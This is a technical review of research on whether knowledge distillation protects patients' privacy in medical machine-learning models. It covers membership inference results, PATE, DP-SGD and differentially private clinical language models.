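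Evidence conflicts on how temperature, the setting that smooths the teacher's probabilities, affects leakage. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reported that a higher temperature reduces leakage, reasoning that nearly uniform answers contain nothing useful to an attacker. Jagielski and colleagues found a mild opposite effect. When they lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.1, the share of members that the attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell to about a quarter, while model accuracy stayed similar. They suspect that the earlier result came from lost accuracy at very high temperatures, up to 10, since a student that learns less also leaks less.

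Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own rule for choosing inputs helps explain the newer finding. They recommended a transfer set on which the teacher's answers have low entropy, and a low temperature reduces entropy by sharpening those answers. Even so, temperature isn't a dependable defence. An attacker who obtains the teacher's smoothed answers can undo the smoothing with simple arithmetic. Nobody has found a way to undo the effect of a low temperature on the student, but Jagielski and colleagues leave open whether one exists.

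Distillation does little for the people in the transfer set, because the student trains directly on their records. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiment, even an attacker without the teacher, who had to train a substitute on similar data, identified up to 1% of the transfer set at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Attackers who knew the teacher did better. These results contradict a weaker test by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in which attackers couldn't identify these records with enough confidence. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had attributed this to the student learning from soft labels and never seeing the true ones.

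Training the teacher and student on the same records, as developers often do to compress a model or improve its accuracy, offered little protection. The attack worked slightly better the more the student relied on the teacher's labels instead of the original ones, probably because the second round of training reinforced what the teacher had memorised.

### Testing on the most exposed records

Jagielski and colleagues studied only plain distillation. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined five defences without a privacy guarantee, two of which use distillation. They argue that the usual evaluations of such defences are misleading because they pool results over all records, use attacks that are weak or not adapted to the defence, and compare the defence with a poor version of DP-SGD.

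To show what pooling hides, they analysed 20,000 undefended models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio test identified 4% of members overall. When the most exposed photograph was in the training data, the test detected it 99.9% of the time.

Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 "canaries", records designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed natural record, in the training data. For an ordinary model, photographs with random wrong labels work well as canaries, because the model can predict such a label only by memorising it. With 500 canaries, 64 models are enough to measure the attack's success.

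Data-free distillation, one of the methods they tested, takes the informal argument to its extreme by training the student on no real images. A second network, guided by the teacher, generates synthetic images, and the student is trained to match the teacher's outputs on them. Some developers had argued that this is private because the synthetic images don't look like the training data. It seemed to be one of the most private of the five defences in the pooled evaluation, but it was the second worst on the canaries. The attack found 72.2% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though the student had never been given the mislabelled photographs or their labels.

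Dataset distillation has a similar name but compresses the data instead of the model. The developer creates a small synthetic dataset and trains new models on it in place of the original records. Researchers have also proposed this as a privacy measure, under the name dataset condensation. Aerni and colleagues did not test it because earlier work had already circumvented it.

The other distillation method, SELENA, held up better at first. The attack found 13.8% of the mislabelled canaries, about twice the rate for ordinary photographs. But SELENA can leak information when the data contains near-duplicates. Suppose a patient has two almost identical radiographs, and software has wrongly labelled one of them as pneumonia. Ten models that did not train on the correctly labelled radiograph label it for the student. On average, six of them trained on its mislabelled twin, which makes them more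 likely to predict pneumonia. The student learns this bias, and an attacker who detects it can infer that the mislabelled image was in the data.

Aerni and colleagues planted pairs like this, and the attack found 52.7% of the mislabelled images. The figure is close to half because each twin was in the training data only half the time, and the leak requires both images. When the twin was always present, the attack was nearly perfect.

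Tang and colleagues proved that an attacker who queries their 25 models once, with the exact record, learns nothing from the combined models. They acknowledged that their analysis doesn't cover attackers who make several queries and that it can fail when similar records have different labels, but they thought such records were unlikely in practice. Aerni and colleagues found such records in CIFAR-10. Medical datasets probably have many more, because patients return for repeat scans and programs that label scans from radiology reports make mistakes. A hospital could partly address this by assigning images to the 25 models by patient rather than individually. Similar images from different patients would remain a problem.

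Cross-distillation, which Aerni and colleagues didn't test, looks at least as vulnerable. When the data is split into 15 parts, twins land in different parts about 93% of the time, and the only teacher that labels one twin has then trained on the other.

### The comparison with DP-SGD

In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's comparison on CIFAR-10, the distilled model was 65.0% accurate, while DP-SGD reached 52.2% even at an ε of about 200. None of the original evaluations of the five defences included a DP-SGD model that was more than 80% accurate.

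Aerni and colleagues tested how well DP-SGD performs when its developer also gives up on a meaningful privacy guarantee. They used the best available training techniques and so little noise that ε was over 3,000 for one version and over 100 million for another. The first reached at least 88% accuracy and the second 91%. With ε this large, the privacy of DP-SGD also has to be tested with attacks.

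The attack found at least 5.5 times as many canaries in the defences of similar accuracy as in the version of DP-SGD with 91% accuracy. The best of the five defences leaked ten times as much as the version with 88% accuracy and was slightly less accurate.

SELENA and data-free distillation have the advantage of high accuracy, at 92% to 93%. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to about 92%, it no longer gave reasonable protection either, so the two distillation methods may be no worse than DP-SGD at the top of the accuracy range. Possibly no method protects the most exposed records there, as Feldman's argument about rare cases would suggest. But a developer who chose either distillation method for the last point or two of accuracy would be giving up the privacy of the most exposed people to get it.

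These results come from one set of small photographs and from planted records, so the exact ratios may not hold for radiographs. Aerni and colleagues didn't test distillation for membership privacy, and the photographs they planted may be more exposed than any real patient would be. Even so, a hospital willing to go without a guarantee now has to explain why it chose distillation over lightly noised DP-SGD, which runs on the same software as the version with a real guarantee.

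### Distilled language models

Zhang and colleagues tested six ways of distilling language models. They fine-tuned teachers from three model families on 5,500 examples of instructions and responses, then distilled them into smaller students using 5,500 different examples. They checked that the two sets shared no duplicates or closely matching phrases. The best attack on each teacher had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98, so the teachers had memorised a great deal.

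Distillation reduced leakage but did not eliminate it in any of the students. Under one strong attack, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method. It was highest for the method in which the student generates its own responses during training and is corrected against the teacher's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that training on text generated by the student generally helps the attacker. Smaller students were more private but less capable.

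They also found that the students reproduced 11.35% of the endings that the teacher could reproduce word for word. Some of those endings may be predictable from the prompt, which their definition of memorisation doesn't exclude. A reduction of almost nine tenths is substantial, and for a hospital worried mainly about a model reciting discharge notes, it might be the most encouraging result in this literature. But a hospital can infer little from it about membership inference, which worked best on the kinds of task where copying was rarer, such as creative writing and brainstorming, and less well on classification and questions about a supplied text, where copying was more common. A hospital that tested only for copied text could therefore miss the risk of membership inference.

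*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, by Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), compares 12 published pairs of teacher and student models, including versions of BERT, Llama and Gemma. Neither the teachers nor the students were consistently easier to attack. Most differences were not statistically significant, and in seven of the ten that were, the student was easier to attack than the teacher.

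The study can't show that distillation adds leakage, which would be surprising, and it is also weak evidence that distillation reduces leakage. Cui and colleagues chose the attacks' thresholds at random, and some of the attacks were right only about 10% of the time. Reversing such an attack's answers would make it about 90% accurate, so these figures reflect the choice of threshold and the differences between the member and non-member texts more than privacy. The study also counts all the teacher's training data as the student's, whether or not the student saw it.

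### What is missing for medical models

Knolle and colleagues measured patient-level attack success against undistilled medical models, but none of these studies did so for a distilled one. The closest is Jagielski and colleagues' experiment on the Texas discharge records, which measured attack success on each record across many models and found some records that distillation barely protected. However, it used very small networks trained on tables of yes/no features, and it measured success by record, not by patient. Cui and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison on US hospital records, in which the language model BERT leaked more than its distilled version, DistilBERT, but it tested only that one pair of models.

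Such an audit could use existing methods. Researchers could train teachers the way Knolle and colleagues trained their models, distil each one with the same transfer set, and score each patient once against the teachers and once against the students. The most important result would be how patients with scores close to 1 against the teachers score against the students. If the transfer set also came from patients, researchers would have to vary which of those patients it included and score them too, because the students are trained directly on their records.

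## Teacher-student schemes that carry a guarantee

Distillation alone provides no privacy guarantee because nothing limits how much one patient's record can change the teacher's answers. A hospital can limit this by splitting its data among many teachers and adding noise to their combined answers, or by training a single teacher with differential privacy.

### A noisy vote among many teachers

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced the voting method, which they called Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). It works like this:

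1. Divide the private records into separate parts, for example 250.
2. Train one teacher on each part, by any method and without added noise.
3. Show all the teachers a public, unlabelled input, such as a radiograph from an open collection, and count their votes for each possible diagnosis.
4. Add random noise to every count and keep only the name of the winning diagnosis.
5. Repeat this for a limited number of public inputs.
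6. Train a student on the public inputs and the winning diagnoses. Release the student, and keep the teachers and the vote counts secret.

Each record is in only one part, so removing it can affect only one teacher. The proof assumes the worst case, in which that teacher's answers change completely. Even then, only one vote moves from one diagnosis to another, and the noise only has to hide that change.

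Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers and Laplace noise with a scale of 20, which changes each count by 20 votes on average. When there are two possible diagnoses, the chance that the noise makes the less popular one win is

(2 + g/20) / (4 × e^(g/20))

where g is the gap between the two counts. The last column of the table shows this chance after the removal of one patient has made one teacher switch to the less popular diagnosis.

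| Vote | Gap | Chance that the less popular diagnosis wins | Same chance after one teacher switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 to 40 | 170 | 0.053%, or about 1 in 1,900 | 0.058% |
| 130 to 120 | 10 | 37.9% | 40.2% |

In the clear vote, the popular diagnosis wins almost every time, with or without the patient, so that result reveals almost nothing about them. A win for the other diagnosis would reveal more, because removing the patient makes it 9% more likely, but it happens only about once in 1,900 votes. In the close vote, both results are common and both reveal something. Agreement among the teachers therefore means that an answer typically reveals less about the patient and is more likely to be correct.

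If the analysis ignores how strongly the teachers agree, each answer uses at most ε = 0.1 of the privacy budget. Papernot and colleagues used the moments accountant, which also tracks the budget in DP-SGD, to calculate a smaller privacy loss when the vote is clear. They tested PATE on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers.

| | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given to the student | 100 | 1,000 |
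| ε if the cost of each answer is added up | 10 | 100 |
| ε by a general composition theorem | 5.8 | 26 |
| ε with credit for agreement | 2.04 | 8.19 |
| Accuracy of the student | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy of a model trained without privacy | 99.2% | 92.8% |

The lower ε depends on how the teachers voted, and therefore on the private records, so publishing it leaks a little information. Papernot and colleagues did not account for this leak in their reported figures, but they estimated that the noise needed to publish ε safely would have a scale below 0.5 for the digits and below 1 for the house numbers.

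In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) had the teachers answer only when enough of them agreed. Checking for agreement also requires noise and uses some of the privacy budget. In another version, the teachers also skip inputs on which the student is already confident of the right answer. Skipping inputs on which the teachers disagreed and switching from Laplace to Gaussian noise together cut ε to a quarter or less and raised accuracy on a task with 150 classes of characters and some mislabelled examples. The shape of the noise may matter less than they thought, since *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) found the two nearly equivalent.

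### Why the hospital releases a student

If the hospital skipped the student and let doctors send new scans to the teachers, with noise added to each vote, every answer would add to the privacy loss. At the noise level above, the general theorem gives an ε of 26 after 1,000 answers, and a busy radiology department could need that many within days. Once the student is trained, the teachers answer no more questions, so the privacy loss stays fixed however often people use the student.

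Training a student also produces weights that are safe to publish. The teachers' weights are unprotected because the teachers were trained without noise. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) warns that exposing the teachers' internals could compromise privacy. Publishing even one teacher would void the guarantee for the patients in its part of the data, and publishing the exact vote counts would remove the noise that the guarantee depends on.

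A student can learn from few labels from the teachers if it also has unlabelled inputs. For the digits, it had 9,000 images, of which the teachers labelled only 100. It ended up more accurate than the teachers' noisy vote, which was right 93.2% of the time. Papernot and colleagues caution that this may work less well on medical data, because diseases, unlike digits, weren't designed to look distinct.

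### Keeping each patient with one teacher

PATE can protect whole patients without extra noise. If a hospital gives all of a patient's records to the same teacher, removing the patient still changes only one vote. The proof holds however much that teacher changes, so a woman with 18 mammograms gets the same ε as a patient with one. If the hospital distributed images among the teachers at random, she could influence up to 18 of them, and her guarantee would be up to 18 times weaker.

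The hospital also has to assign each patient to a teacher in a way that doesn't depend on who else is in the data. If it sorted patients by name and cut the list into 250 equal parts, removing someone near the top would shift other patients across the later cuts and change many teachers. Assigning each patient by a random number fixed in advance avoids this.

By the same reasoning, if each teacher is trained on one hospital's data, the noise hides everything that hospital contributed. But few collaborations have enough hospitals for the teachers' votes to outweigh the noise. *CANAL* (2026), which adapts PATE to outlining structures in medical images, uses three teachers by default because medical collaborations are typically small. Its teachers produce numerical features instead of votes, and it adds noise to their average. One of K teachers can shift that average by at most 2/K, so a small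 group needs a lot of noise. In a test at ε = 8 on ISIC 2018, a set of skin images, the outlines improved steeply as the number of teachers rose to three. The improvement then levelled off, partly because the teachers shared a fixed dataset, so adding one left less data for each.

### What PATE needs

PATE needs inputs that the hospital can safely show to the student. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) notes that PATE can't be applied as it stands without some public data, whereas DP-SGD needs none. Papernot and colleagues considered this a mild restriction because public medical datasets exist. That is true of chest radiographs, but less so of discharge notes or unusual kinds of scan. PATE's guarantee also doesn't cover anyone whose records are in the transfer set.

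The method also needs enough data for many teachers. With noise of scale 20, even a unanimous vote of 25 teachers would give the wrong answer 23% of the time. More teachers make the vote more robust, but each learns from less data. In the house-number test, the average teacher was 83.2% accurate, compared with 92.8% for a model trained on all the data.

Splitting the data works especially badly for rare diseases. Suppose 12 patients in a hospital's data have a certain disease. At most 12 of the 250 teachers were trained on a case, so if the others vote against it, the disease loses by at least 226 votes. The noise would reverse this only about once in 24,000 times. The student would almost never receive an example labelled with the disease, even if the public inputs contained many cases. In a yes/no vote, at least half the teachers have to recognise a disease before it can reliably win, which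 requires well over a hundred patients. This argument applies to very rare diseases, and it doesn't follow that PATE does worse on larger minorities than DP-SGD does.

### PATE and DP-SGD on COVID-19 radiographs

*Privacy-Preserving Detection of COVID-19 in X-Ray Images* (Lange, 2022) compared the two methods on 9,040 chest radiographs, 40% of which showed COVID-19. The table gives each model's share of correct answers. All the models started from weights pretrained on public radiographs of pneumonia.

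| Method | No added noise | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATE, 25 teachers | 79.9% (average teacher) | 74.9% | 40.7% | 40.0% |
| DP-SGD, 18-layer network | 77.5% | 69.3% | 74.1% | 69.6% |
| DP-SGD, 50-layer network | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 72.0% |

None of these results is good. The best ordinary model was 97.6% accurate, and always predicting "no COVID-19" would be right 60% of the time.

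PATE failed completely at ε = 1 because there were too few votes. Lange needed noise with a scale of 278, and by the formula above, even a unanimous vote of 25 teachers would produce the right label only 52% of the time. The actual labels were less accurate than that. PATE's student scored about 40%, which is what a student would score by calling every image COVID-19.

Lange also tried 50 teachers with the smaller network. Each teacher then had 124 images instead of 249, and the average accuracy of teachers without pretraining fell from 76% to 58%.

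The comparison put PATE at a disadvantage because the teachers labelled all 999 images in the student's training set. The noise scale at ε = 1 is close to what the general composition theorem requires for that many answers, so Lange's accounting apparently did not lower the privacy loss when teachers agreed. But labelling only 100 images would still have required a noise scale of about 90, far too much for 25 votes. The dataset was too small. An ensemble of 250 teachers with 249 images each would need about 62,000 images. CheXpert, one of the public collections in Knolle and colleagues' audit, has more than three times as many.

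DP-SGD was also at a disadvantage, because Lange trained these networks in batches of only 8 or 16 images. The smaller network did better at ε = 1 than at ε = 10, even though ε = 1 requires more noise. Differences of a few points, including PATE's lead at ε = 10, therefore mean little.

The student's 999 images came from the original training data. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a hospital that did the same would leave the patients whose images it used unprotected.

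*Privacy in Practice* (Lange, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compares its results with those of an even smaller, earlier test of PATE. In that test, a model trained on 373 radiographs was 71.0% accurate at ε = 5.98, on data where always answering "normal" would score 63%. Lange and colleagues used DP-SGD and reached 75.2% at ε = 1 on the larger dataset. Neither test of PATE used close to the hundreds of teachers in its original experiments, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform on a large medical collection.

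### Distilling a teacher trained with differential privacy

The other route needs only one teacher, which the hospital trains with DP-SGD. The hospital then runs the teacher on a transfer set and trains a student on the outputs without adding more noise. Jagielski and colleagues suggest differential privacy as one way to reduce the leaks they found in ordinary distillation.

If the transfer set is public, the student inherits the teacher's guarantee by the post-processing rule.

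If the hospital has no public discharge notes, it might use its own as the transfer set. Removing a patient would then change the teacher slightly, but it would also remove that patient's notes from the student's training data, and nothing limits how much that changes the student.

A differentially private teacher might predict a 60% probability of heart failure from an unusual note, and it would give a similar answer if it had never trained on that note. But a student trained on the note learns to answer 60%, while a student not trained on it might answer 20%. Anyone who has the note can query the student to tell whether the note was in its training data. A student that generates text could also repeat parts of the note.

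Using notes from different patients for the transfer set preserves the guarantee for the people in the teacher's data but leaves the people in the transfer set without one.

In *Private Speech Classification without Collapse*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with differential privacy on 20,000 voice recordings and a student on 5,000 others. They claim no privacy protection for those 5,000. The task was to classify the speaker's gender into three categories of unequal size. At ε of about 0.5, the teacher put 93% of speakers in one category. Its balanced accuracy, the average share of each category that it classified correctly, was 40%, and the student's was 45%. Guessing would give 33%.

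The student surprisingly outperformed its teacher, but it also learned from the true labels of its 5,000 recordings. In a supplementary test with two categories, models trained directly with differential privacy put essentially everyone in the same category, yet the students still learned something. The teachers' probabilities may have contained information that their final answers didn't, but the true labels are at least as likely an explanation. Wen and colleagues didn't train a student on those labels alone, so it isn't clear how much the private teacher contributed.

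### Four ways to train a model that codes discharge notes

A hospital without public notes can create a transfer set by training a text generator with differential privacy and sampling synthetic notes from it. The generator's guarantee also covers these notes, so a student can train on them freely.

In November 2025, Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, tested this against simpler methods. The task was to read a discharge note and assign diagnosis codes from ICD-9, a standard medical coding system. They used 44,778 training notes from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, and the 50 most common codes. Every method produced a language model with a billion weights:

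- Direct DP-SGD trains the final model on the real notes with differential privacy.
- Synthetic training uses DP-SGD to train a generator with three billion weights, then trains the final model on 44,778 notes that it writes.
- Private distillation trains both a generator and a classifier with DP-SGD, each with three billion weights and half the budget. The generator writes the notes, the classifier scores them, and the final model learns to match those scores.
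- Ordinary training uses the real notes without differential privacy.

The table gives micro-F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model assigns. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct DP-SGD | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Synthetic training | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| Private distillation | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |
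| Ordinary training, no DP | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.521 |

Direct DP-SGD was best at ε = 2, where distillation left each teacher with only ε = 1. Distillation did better at ε = 4 and ε = 6. Dufour and Duncan conclude that distillation is the most practical route to private clinical language models, and report that it kept up to 63% of the ordinary model's performance.

That percentage overstates how well distillation worked. The notes have 4.5 codes on average, so a model that assigned all 50 codes to every note would score about 0.17. Distillation kept 46% of the ordinary model's advantage over that baseline. At ε = 6, the distilled model made about 11 mistakes per note across the 50 yes/no decisions, compared with 5 for the ordinary model. At ε = 2, it made about 27.

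The differences between the private methods are also uncertain. Dufour and Duncan trained each model once, with limited tuning, so the lead of 0.01 at ε = 4 could easily be due to chance. The models also read only the first 512 tokens of each note, or about 17% of the text.

### The missing large classifier

The comparison omits the most obvious alternative to distillation, a three-billion-weight classifier trained with DP-SGD using the whole privacy budget. But Dufour and Duncan report how their classifier teachers performed, and each teacher is such a model trained with half the budget.

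| Budget | Large classifier, direct DP-SGD | Small classifier, direct DP-SGD | Small classifier, private distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.218 | not tested | not tested |
| ε = 2 | 0.282 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| ε = 3 | 0.321 | not tested | not tested |
| ε = 4 | not tested | 0.279 | 0.289 |
| ε = 6 | not tested | 0.304 | 0.330 |

At ε = 2, the large classifier beat every method in the main comparison. Its score at ε = 3 was higher than the distilled model's at ε = 4. Nobody trained the large classifier at ε = 6, but a score slightly above its ε = 3 result would beat distillation there too.

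Much of distillation's apparent advantage over direct DP-SGD therefore seems to come from training a larger model. Dufour and Duncan argue that releasing the teachers instead of the students would not improve accuracy, but their teachers had only half the privacy budget. A hospital that releases the classifier doesn't need a generator, so it can use the whole budget to train the classifier.

Distillation does produce a smaller model. The student takes 13 milliseconds per note instead of 36 and uses about half the memory. That could matter to a hospital with modest computers, although 36 milliseconds is not slow for coding a discharge note. Training both teachers and the student took 38 to 49 hours, compared with 5 to 10 for direct DP-SGD on the small model.

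### What the attack test could detect

Dufour and Duncan also ran a membership inference attack on every model. The attack AUC was between 0.49 and 0.51 for all the private models, which they describe as strong empirical privacy.

The test was too weak to support that. It fitted a simple classifier to five features of each model's output, such as its confidence, and pooled the results over 11,172 notes. Unlike the likelihood-ratio test, it used no reference models. Its AUC was only 0.57 even against the model trained without differential privacy. An attack that barely works on an unprotected model can't show how well the others are protected. A pooled score would also hide a few exposed patients.

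The proof is better evidence, but its guarantee covers only one note at a time. Under the simple rule for groups, a stated ε of 6 becomes 18 for a patient with three notes in the training data. The notes came from 39,540 admissions, so some admissions contributed more than one. Dufour and Duncan split the data by admission to keep patients from appearing in both the training and test sets, but someone admitted twice could still be in both. This could make the attack look weaker, because the model would have trained on other notes from some of the supposed outsiders.

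### Can synthetic notes replace real ones?

Training on synthetic notes gave a micro-F1 of about 0.22 at every privacy budget. If the noise were the main problem, a larger ε should have raised the score. Dufour and Duncan attribute the low score to the quality of the generated text, but they didn't test a generator trained without differential privacy, so they can't tell how much of the loss came from privacy.

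*SynthTextEval* (2025) made that comparison on another ICD-9 coding task. Classifiers trained on synthetic notes did worse than classifiers trained on real notes even when the generator had no privacy protection, and worse still when it had a guarantee of ε = 8. On two other tasks, which involved finding mentions in the text and linking those that refer to the same thing, synthetic notes did much worse than real ones, but differential privacy made almost no difference.

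In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) report better results from a generator that writes a note one section at a time from a list of medical terms. They trained it on 122,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV. They then trained classifiers on either real notes or synthetic versions of the same notes to assign 20 broad groups of diagnoses, and tested the classifiers on real notes.

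| Training notes | Micro-F1 | Average AUC across diagnosis groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.570 | 0.589 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.523 | 0.502 |
| Synthetic, ε = 5 | 0.548 | 0.503 |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 0.519 | 0.513 |

An AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing, although Wu and colleagues call the performance comparable to that of classifiers trained on real notes, and the micro-F1 scores are close. A classifier can get a respectable micro-F1 by predicting the most common groups for everyone, and those trained on synthetic notes seem to have learned to do little more than that. The classifier trained on real notes wasn't much better, probably because there were only 204 notes for both training and testing. The experiment is too small to show whether synthetic notes can replace real ones.

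Two physicians each reviewed 20 of the notes. One found no clinical problems in 45% of those they reviewed, while the other found errors such as describing omeprazole, a drug for stomach acid, as an antibiotic.

Differential privacy seemed to prevent the generator from leaking identities. Wu and colleagues planted five made-up identities in the training data, each repeated 100 times. Without differential privacy, three of them appeared in the synthetic notes. At ε = 8, none did, even though the formal guarantee is practically meaningless for text repeated that often.

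This method also shows another way to lose the guarantee. Each synthetic note starts from the terms in a real one, and more than half of the MIMIC-IV notes that Wu and colleagues examined contained at least one term found in no other note. In some experiments, they gave the generator the real notes' terms unchanged. The generator's guarantee still covered its training data, but it did not protect the patients whose terms the generator received. The results in the table come from the safer version, which adds noise to the terms first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even this version's guarantee covers notes, not patients.

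### Adding the noise to the student

A hospital can avoid synthetic notes by training the student on real notes with DP-SGD. The teacher should be a public model or another model that never trained on those notes. If it did train on them, it needs its own privacy guarantee, and the hospital has to add the two privacy budgets.

*DP-OPD* (Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses a public teacher in this way for language models. The student is given the start of a private text and often generates the continuation itself. The teacher then assigns probabilities to each next word, and the student trains on them with DP-SGD. Training on its own text teaches the student to recover from its mistakes, which may be especially useful when noise has made it less reliable.

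Khadem and colleagues tested the method on reviews of restaurants and other businesses and on patent abstracts, at ε = 2 for each text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The student scored 41.7 on the reviews and 30.6 on the patents. An earlier method, which trains a private teacher and distils it through synthetic text, scored 44.2 and 32.4. They took the earlier method's scores from its original paper instead of rerunning it, and they didn't test medical text.

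The paper also quotes scores for a model about nine times larger than the student, trained directly with DP-SGD at the stricter budget of ε = 1. This model scored 26.8 on the reviews and 21.9 on the patents, far better than either distilled student. A hospital with the computers to run the larger model would get better predictions and a stronger guarantee by training it directly.
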